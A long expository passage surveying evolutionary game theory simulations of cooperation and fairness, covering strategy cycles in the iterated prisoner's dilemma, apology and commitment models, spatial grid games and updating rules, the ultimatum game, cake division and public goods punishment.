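Defection can break down in a similar way. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Against defectors it always defects, so it can also spread among them by chance. Once it exceeds about 26% of the population, a strategy that cooperates for two rounds before copying can invade. Suspicious Tit for Tat copies the invader's first move, and the invader ignores the opening defection, so both cooperate from the second round on.

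García and van Veelen's players were finite automata with no limit on the number of states. Mutation could add or delete a state, or change a state's move or its transitions. Starting from unconditional defectors, populations of 512 and 1,024 moved back and forth between defection and cooperation. To find out why, the researchers treated a population as settled when one strategy made up at least 90% of it, then classified each departure from an equilibrium. In populations above 500, more than 80% of the departures were invasions in which a neutral variant opened the way for another strategy, and in populations of 1,000 the share was as high as 100%.

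Hoffmann credits Boyd and Lorberbaum with showing theoretically in 1987 that, under normal conditions, no strategy can repel invaders forever. An invasion can succeed without random drift if two variants arrive together. For example, a few Suspicious Tit for Tat players and a few Tit for Two Tats players might enter a Tit for Tat population. Tit for Tat retaliates against the suspicious players' opening defection, and the two sides then take turns defecting, so Tit for Tat averages 2.5 per round. Tit for Two Tats ignores the defection and earns 3 per round from the second round on. Since it also earns 3 per round against everyone else, it spreads.

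García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated players will also go through cycles, because the theory covers every deterministic strategy. They think the way new strategies arise matters more for the level of cooperation than how clever the players are. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found a similar result for players that choose probabilistically. Whether their populations ended in cooperation or defection depended on the mutation rate, the replacement rate and the players' memory.

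Short runs can miss these changes. Fogel's 1993 simulations, most of which ran for 200 generations and a few for 1,000, showed cooperation emerging but were too short to show whether it would collapse. Lindgren, who found cycles in 1991, ran his simulations for up to 90,000 generations.

### When mistakes protect cooperation

Mistakes can stop the drift by making players use responses that had gone unused. Hoffmann found cycles in simulations without errors, and he and Waring later found that the cycles stopped once players made mistakes. Hourigan and Eck's permanent defectors had a similar effect because they also kept testing whether players would retaliate.

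But this works only if mistakes put unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage, which depends on the strategies they meet. The following figures are for long games with a 1% error rate.

| Resident strategy | Residents' average | Unconditional cooperator's average among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 2.96 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Pavlov | 2.95 | 1.5 |

In a population of Tit for Tat players, mistakes cause selection to favor unconditional cooperators, who otherwise spread only by drift. Generous players are almost as vulnerable to these cooperators as they were without mistakes. Only Pavlov resists invasion by unconditional cooperators, so *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* calls it evolutionarily stable, provided that errors are rare and the benefit of receiving help is large enough relative to the cost of giving it. If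 helping costs c and gives the partner b, the condition 2R > T + P becomes b > 2c.

The claim that no strategy can win holds for players who never make mistakes, but it needs qualifying for players who do. Mistakes do not guarantee stability, though, since Lindgren's populations still cycled when players made them.

### Commitment, intention recognition and apology

The remedies so far work only through players' moves, so the other player has to guess whether a defection was deliberate. The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and their colleagues gave some agents more direct ways to deal with this problem.

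Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics* describes one of the group's models, in which a player can propose a binding commitment before a single prisoner's dilemma and pay to arrange it. If the other player accepts and then defects, it owes the proposer compensation. If the other player refuses, they do not play. Two kinds of free rider threaten the proposers. Fake committers accept and then defect, which stops being worthwhile once the compensation exceeds what they save by not cooperating. Commitment free riders cooperate if another player arranges a deal but never pay to arrange one themselves.

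Free riders do poorly against one another because they both defect. Arranging a deal takes k from a proposer's payoff, or k/2 from each player when both propose, and mutual cooperation gives each player b − c. In a population split evenly between proposers and free riders, the proposers do better if k is less than two thirds of b − c. Commitments therefore help more when k is small relative to the gains from cooperation.

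Intention recognition can reduce that cost. Some of the group's agents predict whether a partner will cooperate using a Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as evidence comes in. The evidence includes the partner's current signals and the trust built up in earlier rounds, but not the partner's reputation with others. In a combined model, agents propose a commitment only when they are unsure of their prediction. This improves cooperation most when commitments are costly and cooperation is very beneficial.

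In a repeated game, agreements must also survive mistakes. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models a hundred agents who play ten rounds on average and tend to imitate more successful agents. Cooperation has a cost of c = 1 and a benefit of b = 2, arranging a deal costs 0.25, and the compensation for breaking one is 4. When agents could not apologize, the most successful ones proposed deals, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game after a breach. Even this strategy produced more cooperation than a game without commitments. But if each player slips in 10% of moves, a deal lasts fewer than four rounds on average.

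The researchers then let an agent that had defected pay its partner an amount γ as an apology, after which the agreement continued. An agent that always defects and apologizes earns b − γ a round from a cooperative partner, while one that keeps its word earns b − c, where c is the cost of cooperating. When γ was less than c, agents that defected and apologized therefore took over, and cooperation fell. Apology worked best when γ was above c and below the compensation for breaking the agreement. In one version with frequent mistakes, it remained successful until γ reached about 7, above which revenge did better again.

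When agents could choose both how much to offer and how much to demand, those that demanded more than they offered always did badly. Apology mattered most when mistakes were frequent and mattered little when cooperation brought only a small benefit.

These results agree with an idea from signaling research. According to *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, an exploiter can apologize as easily as anyone else, so an apology alone is weak evidence of good intentions. Compensation costs an exploiter more than they stand to gain, but someone who wants the relationship to continue can recover the cost later. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also cite experiments in which people forgave more often when the apology was costlier.

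The group later modeled guilt as a count of an agent's own transgressions. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent gives up some of its payoff to lower it. Agents that did this regardless of their partner's attitude lost to agents without guilt. Cooperation could flourish when agents with guilt gave up payoff only if a defecting partner also did.

Pereira and Saptawijaya consider this work part of machine ethics, which tries to make machines able to make moral decisions. They distinguish an individual realm, in which a single program reasons about cases such as the trolley problem, from a collective realm, in which norms emerge in populations. They expect that combining the two will help in designing groups of robots that cooperate. They also hold that morality is a pattern of functions that does not depend on what the agents are made of, so we can learn something about human morality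 from a simulation.

In these models, the researchers supplied the agents' abilities, and selection determined only how common the agents with those abilities became. No population invented apology, and in the main version the researchers also set its price. According to *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, that price could represent either a legal rule or a standard that peers set for one another. Pereira and Saptawijaya ask whether results about evolving populations also apply to groups of reasoning agents that meet repeatedly. Early work on some learning methods suggests that they do in a broad class of situations, but it is not yet known which abilities and circumstances this covers.

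## Neighbourhoods, updating rules and other simulation choices

In most of the simulations described so far, any player could meet any other. Cooperators who never retaliate do badly in such a population, because any defector can exploit them. In 1992 Martin Nowak and the biologist Robert May gave every player a fixed place on a grid and let it play only with its neighbours. Unconditional cooperators survived there without memory or any way of recognising one another. Critics soon asked how much of this result came from the neighbourhoods and how much from the order in which the program updated its players.

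### Cooperators on a grid

Nowak and May filled a square grid with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. In each generation, every player plays one prisoner's dilemma with each of its eight surrounding neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Each square then takes the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, and all squares update at the same time. The payoffs are R = 1 and P = S = 0, and the experimenter varies T above 1. The simulation is deterministic after the starting arrangement is set.

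Nowak (2006) shows in *Evolutionary Dynamics* that a lone cooperator scores nothing and disappears at once, but a block of nine can grow. The table gives the scores of such a block and the defectors around it at T = 1.62. Defectors further out score 0.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | D 1.62 | D 3.24 | D 4.86 | D 3.24 | D 1.62 |
| **B** | D 3.24 | C 3 | C 5 | C 3 | D 3.24 |
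| **C** | D 4.86 | C 5 | C 8 | C 5 | D 4.86 |
| **D** | D 3.24 | C 3 | C 5 | C 3 | D 3.24 |
| **E** | D 1.62 | D 3.24 | D 4.86 | D 3.24 | D 1.62 |

The cooperator in the middle has the highest score and touches all the others, so no cooperator changes. The defector at A3 exploits three cooperators and scores 4.86, but its neighbour at B3 scores 5, so A3 starts to cooperate. So do A2 and A4, which also touch B3. The defector at A1 touches only one cooperator, which scores 3, so it copies a neighbouring defector that scores 3.24. In one generation, the block grows from nine cooperators to 21. If T were above 5/3, A3 would outscore B3, and the block would survive without growing.

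A defector at the corner of a large block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5T, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 8, so the defector scores more when T is above 1.6. Between 1.6 and 5/3, cooperators advance along straight edges and defectors advance at corners. Clusters grow, collide and break up without end, and the share of cooperators stays near 30% from most starting arrangements. Cooperators dominate at lower values of T, and defectors dominate at higher values.

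In the 1992 version, each player also played one game against itself, which makes sense if a square holds a group instead of an individual. This adds a point to every cooperator's score and moves the range to between 1.8 and 2. In that range, the share of cooperators settled at about 0.318, almost regardless of the starting grid. Nowak and May derived this figure, 12 ln 2 − 8, as an approximation for the pattern that spreads from one defector in a field of cooperators, but they did not know why it also fitted random starts.

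In *Social Order in Artificial Worlds*, the sociologist Michael Macy (1998) describes how a rule that makes its carriers sacrifice something can still spread if the benefit goes to other carriers of the same rule. This applies on the grid because players copy their neighbours, so a cooperator's neighbours are often cooperators too.

### Updating one player at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that social systems seldom have a clock that makes everyone change at once. They placed a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. When all players updated together, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. When players updated one at a time in random order, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened from every starting arrangement with at least one defector.

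The scores at a straight edge may explain why. When T = 1.85 and players also play themselves, a defector beside a straight edge of cooperators scores 5.55 and the cooperators on the edge score 6, so the defector's square switches to cooperation. If the whole row switches together, the edge stays straight and moves forward. If one square switches alone, it sticks out. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and score 7.4, while the best cooperator next to that square scores 7, so the square goes back to defection at its next turn. Updating squares one at a time thus removes the cooperators' advantage along edges but leaves the defectors' advantage at corners.

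Huberman and Glance found that cooperation returned when players updated one at a time but compared out-of-date scores, and that longer delays produced more cooperation.

In a 1994 reply, Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer tried updating one player at a time, letting lower scorers sometimes win a square, and scattering players irregularly instead of on a grid. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of T. Grilo and Correia note in *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?* that the reply presented its results as snapshots of the grid, which makes it hard to measure how much the updating order mattered. Nowak's later book gives a clear example at T = 1.59, in which a block of nine cooperators invades a world of defectors even though players update one at a time. He also grants that random updating roughens straight edges, which favours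 defectors.

Both sides were right, but about different values of T, the temptation to defect. Huberman and Glance showed that cooperation depended on simultaneous updating in the range of T that produces the famous patterns. The reply showed that cooperation can survive without simultaneous updating when T is smaller. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, rebuilt the model and checked this on an 81 × 81 grid at T = 1.85, changing one assumption at a time.

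| Change | Long-run share of cooperators |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 32% |
| Players choose at random in 4% of updates | about 15% |
| Players choose at random in 5% of updates | about 3% |
| No games against oneself | none |
| Players update one at a time | none |
| P = 0.1 instead of 0 | none |

In the runs without self-play and with P = 0.1, a few clusters could survive if the run started with very many cooperators, but a little noise removed them. The last row is a problem for the original model, because the game is strictly a prisoner's dilemma only if P is greater than S. With P = 0.1, a defector beside a straight edge of cooperators earns 0.6 from its six games with defectors, including itself. This raises its total from 5.55 to 6.15, just above the 6 that the edge cooperators earn, so the cooperators stop advancing.

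The result is much more robust at T = 1.3. When Izquierdo and colleagues made all four changes at once, with 5% random choices, more than half the players still cooperated in the long run.

Grilo and Correia found that the effect of updating order depends almost entirely on how players imitate. They simulated 2,500 players and varied the share that updated at the same time. Under one common rule, a player picks a random neighbour and copies it only if that neighbour scored more, with a probability that grows with the difference in their scores. The updating order hardly changed the level of cooperation under this rule, but it had a large effect when players sometimes copied neighbours who had done worse. In their earlier work, having players update at different times had usually increased cooperation, the opposite of what Huberman and Glance had found.

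### Benefits, costs and the number of neighbours

A grid is one kind of network. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, looked for a condition that covers many others. Each player has k neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, who then receives a benefit b, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Selection favours cooperation if

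b/c > k.

If helping costs 1 and brings the neighbour 5, selection favours cooperation on a network where everyone has four neighbours, because the benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 is greater than the number of neighbours. It does not favour cooperation if everyone has eight neighbours. "Favours" here means that a single cooperator has a better chance of taking over the population than a neutral newcomer would.

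The rule assumes death-birth updating, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Because copies stay close together, a cooperator competing for the place has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector. The cooperator therefore gains one extra b but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its payoff is higher than the defector's when b > kc.

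Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the condition for cooperation differs across the three updating rules they studied. Under birth-death updating, a successful player reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Selection then never favours cooperation, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. Under imitation, where a player either copies a neighbour or keeps its own strategy, the ratio must exceed k + 2, where k is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, a ratio of 5 is therefore high enough under death-birth updating but too low under imitation.

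These conditions also assume weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on a player's success. When payoffs matter more, cooperators may persist even where the conditions are not met, but the updating rule still has a large effect. *Social Dilemmas*, part of EvoLudo, the mathematician Christoph Hauert's online collection of simulations, reports about 90% cooperators in one lattice game under death-birth updating, and about 30% under either birth-death updating or copying of better-scoring neighbours.

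Real networks are less regular. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) found that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over if it starts in a well-connected place in a network where some players have many more neighbours than others. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) replaced k, the number of neighbours, with an effective number for networks whose ties differ in strength.

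### Less cooperation in the snowdrift game

Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that neighbourhoods can also reduce cooperation. They used the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift and each would prefer the other to shovel. Its payoffs rank in the same order as in Chicken.

Suppose getting home is worth 10 and clearing the road costs 6, a cost two shovellers split. Then T = 10, R = 7, S = 4 and P = 0. If a share x of a well-mixed population shovels, a shoveller expects 7x + 4(1 − x) and a shirker expects 10x. The two payoffs are equal at x = 4/7, so about 57% of players cooperate at equilibrium even without spatial structure.

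In the snowdrift game, cooperation is often lower on a grid than in a well-mixed population, and for some payoffs it disappears. A compact block of cooperators protects its members in the prisoner's dilemma, but according to EvoLudo, a defector beside such a block does very well in the snowdrift game, and cooperators survive only in thin strands. For players who cooperate with a certain probability, EvoLudo reports about 10% cooperation on a grid where everyone updates at once, against 30% in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs. If these players update at different times, the grid raises cooperation instead. Simultaneous updating had the opposite effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where it increased cooperation.

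Neighbourhoods have a limited benefit even in the prisoner's dilemma. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) compared grids with well-mixed populations across many payoffs and found that space promoted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for "a small but important parameter range".

### Reproduction, imitation and learning

When a square changes strategy on Nowak and May's grid, the change can represent a player dying and being replaced by a neighbour's offspring, or a living player copying a neighbour. The program is the same either way, so researchers often apply such models to culture, where evolution means a change in beliefs and norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains. But the two readings can give different results when the details of copying differ, as the network conditions show.

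Macy distinguishes reproduction, which changes how common each strategy is in a population, from individual learning by reinforcement, which changes how likely one individual is to use each of the rules it already has. A learner repeats what worked for it and drops what did not, without looking at anyone else's score.

In a population of defectors, reproduction and imitation can only copy defection, and a lone mutant who cooperates earns less than everyone else. Learners, however, can start cooperating with no cooperator to copy. Pavlov can serve as a very crude example, since two Pavlov players who start by defecting cooperate from the second round on. They do so only because they treat a score of 1 as a failure. Learners satisfied with 1 would go on defecting, so the programmer decides the outcome by setting that threshold.

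Macy also describes a simulation he built with John Skvoretz, in which strangers learned to read signs of one another's character. Cooperation could evolve in a single prisoner's dilemma under certain conditions. Danielson's agents could read each other perfectly from the start, but the strangers in this simulation first had to agree locally on what the signs meant.

### Population size, mutation and available strategies

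A strategy that selection works against while it is rare can spread by chance more easily in a small population. In the ten-round game between Tit for Tat and constant defection, now played in a finite population where nobody plays itself, Tit for Tat outscores defection once more than (N + 20)/17 of the N players use it. In a population of 20, the size Axelrod used, three players are enough. In a population of 1,000 it takes 61, and selection works against Tit for Tat until then. Chance can quite easily turn one mutant into three, but hardly ever into 61. This fits García and van Veelen's finding that neutral variants, which selection does not hold back, made most invasions of large populations possible.

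Large populations also produce more mutants. If one newborn in a thousand is a mutant, a population of 1,000 gets about one per generation, while a population of 20 gets about one every fifty generations. A small population may therefore look stable in a short run because few mutants have appeared.

The rate of mutation can matter as much as its presence. On the grid, where a mutation is a random choice of strategy, raising the rate from 4% to 5% cut cooperation from 15% to 3%. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) studied populations whose strategies respond only to the previous round. They found that small but recurrent invasions by mutants could make a population oscillate, sometimes chaotically, when it would otherwise have settled down. The set of strategies mattered too, since adding Generous Tit for Tat raised overall cooperation. Nowak and May's players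 had only two strategies, so we cannot tell from their grid whether a retaliator would have displaced the cooperators.

### Checks before believing a result

Izquierdo and colleagues advise modellers to test robustness, to explore the range of parameters, and to claim nothing beyond what they have tried. They also warn that assumptions interact, so changing them one at a time is not enough. For the simulations in this field, that suggests at least the following:

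- Repeat the run with many random seeds and report how often each outcome occurs.
- Change the updating order and the imitation rule, separately and together.
- Let players err and let mutation continue, at several rates.
- Move the payoffs away from borderline values such as P = S.
- Use larger populations and longer runs, since cooperation that lasts 200 generations may collapse later.
- Add strategies designed to exploit the winner.
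- Switch selection off and compare, as Golbeck did.
- Publish the code, and have someone else rebuild the model from its description. Researchers who rebuilt Axelrod's norms game, a simulation of punishment, could not reliably get his result.

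## Fair division in ultimatum and bargaining simulations

In bargaining games, players decide how to divide a sum, so a simulation can test whether equal division evolves. The prisoner's dilemma can't be used to test this, because two players who cooperate always get equal payoffs and have no choice about the split.

### The ultimatum game

Werner Güth and colleagues introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. They play only once.

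Suppose the proposer proposes to keep 9 out of 10 euros and offers 1. A responder who cares only about money accepts, because 1 euro is better than nothing, and would accept any other positive offer for the same reason. A proposer who expects this offers the smallest possible amount. The responder could threaten to reject anything below half, but once a low offer has been made, carrying out the threat only loses the responder money.

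Real people behave differently. According to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, proposers in Western industrialised societies most often offer 40% to 50%, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. Rejection is a form of costly punishment. In the example, the responder gives up 1 euro to deprive the proposer of 9.

### When proposers know what responders have accepted

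Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, gave each player two numbers: p, the share it offers as proposer, and q, the smallest share it accepts as responder. They began with a simplified game that allows only a low offer and a high one. The table shows payoffs when the low offer is 10% and the high offer 40%. Each payoff is a player's total from one game in each role, with a sum of 1 at stake in each game.

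| | Against selfish | Against lenient | Against fair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Selfish** (offers low, accepts low) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| **Lenient** (offers high, accepts low) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fair** (offers high, accepts only high) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

In a population of only selfish and fair players, the fair ones win once they exceed 40%. Lenient players undermine them, much as unconditional cooperators undermine Tit for Tat. Fair and lenient players earn the same from each other, but a lenient player earns 0.7 from a selfish mutant and a fair one only 0.6, because the fair player turns down the low offer. Each selfish mutant therefore slightly increases the share of lenient players relative to fair ones. Once lenient players outnumber fair ones by more than two to one, selfish players earn more than everyone else and take over.

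Now suppose that players who make high offers sometimes find out that a responder accepts low ones, and so lower their average offer to such responders from 40% to 30%. A fair player then earns 1.1 from a lenient one, and the lenient player earns 0.9. Fair players outscore lenient ones in any mixture, and they need only 30% of the population to outscore selfish players. A few fair players in a selfish population still do worse than the selfish ones, but Nowak and colleagues show that random mutation favours the fair strategy in the long run.

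In one simulation of the ultimatum game, each of 100 players could have any value of p, the share it offered, and q, the smallest share it would accept. Players reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and offspring differed slightly from their parents. When proposers knew nothing about responders, offers and demands evolved to nearly zero. In other runs, a fraction of the population learned of each accepted deal. A proposer offered either its own p or the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller, and occasionally tried a little less. As the informed fraction grew, both offers and demands approached one half. A responder who rejects a low offer gives up that share but avoids a reputation for accepting little, which would bring low offers from other proposers.

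The model's equal split also depends on allowing only strategies with p + q ≤ 1. Nowak and colleagues imposed this limit on the grounds that players should not demand less for themselves as proposers than as responders. Without it, a proposer with perfect information would have to offer whatever the responder demanded, and offers would evolve to nearly the whole sum. With the limit, information still raises offers, but a player that offers as much as it demands cannot offer more than one half.

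Reputation can favour high offers in the ultimatum game because selection compares players within a population, where a player known to accept little earns less than its neighbours. *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) objects that reputation gives no direct reason to prefer high offers, since everyone plays both roles and any split a whole population agrees on gives each player half on average. A fair population is indeed no richer than a selfish one, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a population of cooperators is richer than one of defectors.

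### Fairness through chance and mutation

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) presents a model of 100 players in which fair offers can evolve even though proposers know nothing about responders.

| | Nowak and colleagues | Rand and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **What proposers know** | Sometimes, the lowest offer a responder has accepted | Nothing |
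| **Effect of payoff on reproduction** | Proportional | Adjustable, from almost none to very strong |
| **Mutants** | Close to their parents | Any offer and any demand, at random |
| **Limit on strategies** | p + q ≤ 1 | None |

In Rand and colleagues' model, a responder who rejects a low offer always loses something, but the proposer loses more. Suppose one player offers 40% and demands at least 40%, while another offers 30% and demands at least 30%. The second accepts the first's offer, so the first earns 0.6 and the second 0.4. The first rejects the second's offer, so neither earns anything more, and the more demanding player finishes ahead.

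If mutations are rare, at most two strategies are present at a time. If selection is also weak, the most common strategy is the one with the largest average advantage over a random rival.

- With probability x, the rival demands no more than x and accepts the player's offer. The player then earns 1 − x and the rival x, an advantage of 1 − 2x.
- If the rival offers some p of at least x, the player accepts and earns p while the rival earns 1 − p, an advantage of 2p − 1. Over all values of p from x to 1, this adds up to x − x².

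The total is x(1 − 2x) + x − x² = 2x − 3x², which is largest when x = 1/3. Demanding more than a third beats more rivals, but by a smaller margin.

If mutations are very frequent, every strategy is present at once. The best strategy is then to offer half, which many responders will accept, and to accept any offer. At intermediate rates, the most common strategy combines these features. With 100 players and a 4% mutation rate, the formulas of Rand and colleagues give an offer of about 42% and a minimum acceptable offer of about 17%.

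For some combinations of selection strength and mutation rate, simulations by Rand and colleagues produced average offers of 30% to 50% and average demands of 20% to 35%, similar to those in experiments. Under strong selection, both fell towards zero. The researchers also had 140 people play the game online for 40 cents. People who found it harder to tell who was successful in daily life, which the researchers took as a sign of weak selection, offered and demanded more. People who thought first impressions were unreliable, which they took as a sign of frequent mutation, offered more but did not demand more. Both findings fit the model, but a single survey question is a very rough measure of either selection strength or mutation rate.

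Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the model's result comes mainly from how it produces mutants. A random mutant offers and demands one half on average, whatever its parent did, so mutation pushes both numbers up while selection pushes them down. When Akdeniz and van Veelen made mutants resemble their parents, offers and demands were lower, and selection had to be weaker for them to reach experimental levels. They add that matching experimental averages proves little, because offers and demands average one half with no selection at all, and adjusting the strength of selection can produce any average between zero and one half.

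Rand and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They reported similar results for mutants that resemble their parents, and pointed out that both the most common strategy and the average were fair. But Akdeniz and van Veelen compared more than averages, and in their analysis both versions of the model predict that accepting anything is the most common policy and that higher demands are steadily rarer. This pattern does not appear in laboratory experiments. They conclude that a model needs some way for rejection to benefit the person who rejects, as it does when reputation matters. Rand and colleagues had found only a few studies that reported how demands were distributed, and the results of those studies conflicted.

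### Dividing a cake

A proposer and a responder have different powers, but players with identical roles can also end up with unequal shares. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms considers two people who each write down a claim to part of a cake. If the claims add up to more than the cake, neither gets any; otherwise, each gets what they claimed. When Nydegger and Owen had pairs of people divide a dollar, every pair split it equally.

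Self-interest alone does not explain equal division, because every pair of positive claims that adds up to the whole cake is a Nash equilibrium. If one player claims two thirds, for example, the other can do no better than claim one third. But in an evolving population, players with the same strategy meet one another. If everyone claims 60%, nobody gets anything, and a mutant that claims 30% does better. If everyone claims 30%, a mutant that claims slightly more does better. Skyrms calls this the "Darwinian Veil of Ignorance", because a strategy cannot depend on which of the two players will carry it. Among populations in which everyone makes the same claim, only the one claiming half is stable.

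A population can also settle into a mixture of claims. Suppose the only possible claims are 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) and 2/3 (greedy), and half the population is modest and half is greedy.

- Modest players always get 1/3.
- Greedy players get 2/3 from modest players and nothing from one another, which averages 1/3.
- A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from modest players and nothing from greedy ones, which averages 1/4.

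A fair player who enters a population split evenly between greedy and modest players earns less than everyone else and dies out. The population also returns to an even split if disturbed, because greedy players earn less than modest ones when they exceed half the population and more when they fall below it. On average, this population wastes a third of the cake. Under the replicator dynamics, with the rest of the population split evenly, fair players die out if they start at 17% but take over if they start at 18%.

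### How often equal division evolves

In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting populations to measure how common such traps are when players divide ten dimes.

| Claims in the final population | Share of starts |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone claims 5 | 62.2% |
| Some claim 4, others 6 | 27.5% |
| Some claim 3, others 7 | 8.8% |
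| Some claim 2, others 8 | 1.5% |
| Some claim 1, others 9 | under 0.1% |

With smaller or larger units of money, 57% to 63% of starts ended in equal division. Smaller units do make the traps milder, because the most common trap is always the one closest to equality. With a hundred pennies, that trap is a mixture of claims of 49 and 51.

Occasional experimentation can also free a population from a trap, but it may take a very long time. In the trap where two thirds of the players claim 4 and the rest claim 6, everyone earns 4 on average. A player who claims 5 earns more only if more than 80% of the population claims 5 or less. In a population of 10,000, that means 1,334 of the players claiming 6 must switch to 5 at about the same time.

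In Skyrms's book, players can also escape the trap by meeting their own kind more often than chance would predict. If a share s of the population uses a strategy, its players meet one another with probability s + e(1 − s), where e measures the correlation. Fair players benefit most, because they get more from their own kind than modest or greedy players do. When e is 0.2, the trap disappears and almost every starting population ends in equal division. Skyrms presented this as perhaps "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice".

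### Who meets whom

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, object that Skyrms says little about why players with the same strategy would tend to meet. Relatives may live near one another and inherit the same strategy, but Skyrms wanted his account to cover cultural change and deliberate choice too. If people choose their strategies and have some say over whom they meet, only fair players have a reason to seek one another out, because modest players get 1/3 from anyone and greedy players do best to avoid one another.

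The table shows how this affects the trap with claims of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Modest and greedy players each earn 1/3 in every row, so a lone fair player can invade only if it earns more than 1/3.

| Who meets their own kind | Modest players in the trap | Lone fair player's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone by chance | 50% | 0.25 |
| Everyone more often (e = 0.2) | 62.5% | 0.35 |
| Only fair players more often (e = 0.2) | 50% | 0.30 |
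| Fair players more often (e = 0.2), greedy players less often (e = −0.2) | 37.5% | 0.25 |

Fair players need an e above 1/3 to escape the trap when only they sort themselves, but an e just above 1/6 is enough when everyone does. In the simulations of D'Arms and colleagues, the trap likewise vanished when everyone met their own kind more often and returned when only fair players did. When greedy players also avoided one another, about 67% more starting populations fell into the trap, and a penalty for being choosy about partners added another 13% or so.

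### Fair division among neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms replaced random meetings with a grid of 10,000 players, each of whom divided ten dimes with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of random starts, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. In every exception, fewer than 17 players had started out claiming five dimes. When players got random new neighbours in each generation, equal division won only 68% to 70% of the time, so the result depended on having fixed neighbours. A different rule for copying neighbours made almost no difference.

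A patch of fair players grows because of the scores at its edge. A fair player one row behind the edge earns 5 from each of its eight neighbours, or 40 in total. A greedy player claiming 6 just across the edge gets nothing from the three fair players it touches and at most 6 from each of the other five, or 30 in total. Fair players at the edge therefore never have a reason to switch to claiming 6.

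*Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* answers D'Arms and colleagues with a spatial model of the same kind. Players in it copy their neighbours, so similar strategies cluster without the modeller having to build in the correlation. The reply works best for people who cannot easily change whom they deal with, such as villagers. D'Arms and colleagues expected greedy players to look for modest partners, but players on a grid cannot leave their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms also had all players update at once, a choice that determined the outcome for some payoffs on Nowak and May's grid.

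D'Arms and colleagues also ask which real situations resemble the game, since people rarely divide a windfall in front of a referee. They suggest the cake could stand for the proceeds of joint work, which the partners lose if they cannot agree on a split. (They set aside a further doubt about whether a habit of claiming half has much to do with a concept of justice.) *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* models joint work by letting players first decide whether to cooperate, then bargain over the proceeds if both do. Cooperation and equal division are both more likely in the combined game than in either game alone.

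## Punishment in norms games and public goods games

A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game gives up the offered amount to punish the person who made the offer. In a larger group, someone who takes advantage of the others harms all of them, and any of them could punish that person. But punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each would rather someone else did it.

### The public goods game

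Economists study this situation with the public goods game. Suppose five players can each put one unit into a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among all five, including those who put nothing in. Each unit contributed returns 3/5 = 0.6 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.4 overall, whatever the others do.

If all five players contribute, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If nobody does, each gets 0. If one player withholds while the other four contribute, that player gets 2.4 and the other four get 1.4 each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for five people, but Tit for Tat works poorly in it, because a player who answers a free rider by withholding also hurts the three people who contributed.

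Costly punishment avoids this by letting players pick a target. Suppose anyone may pay 1 to take 1 from another player after seeing the contributions. The table shows payoffs when one player withholds and the other four contribute.

| | Withholder | Contributor who does not punish | Punisher | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Nobody punishes** | 2.4 | 1.4 | – | 8 |
| **One player punishes** | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 6 |
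| **All four punish** | −1.6 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

One punisher is enough to make withholding worse than contributing, which would have left the withholder with 2. But using punishment reduces the group's gains, and if all four punish, it wipes them out.

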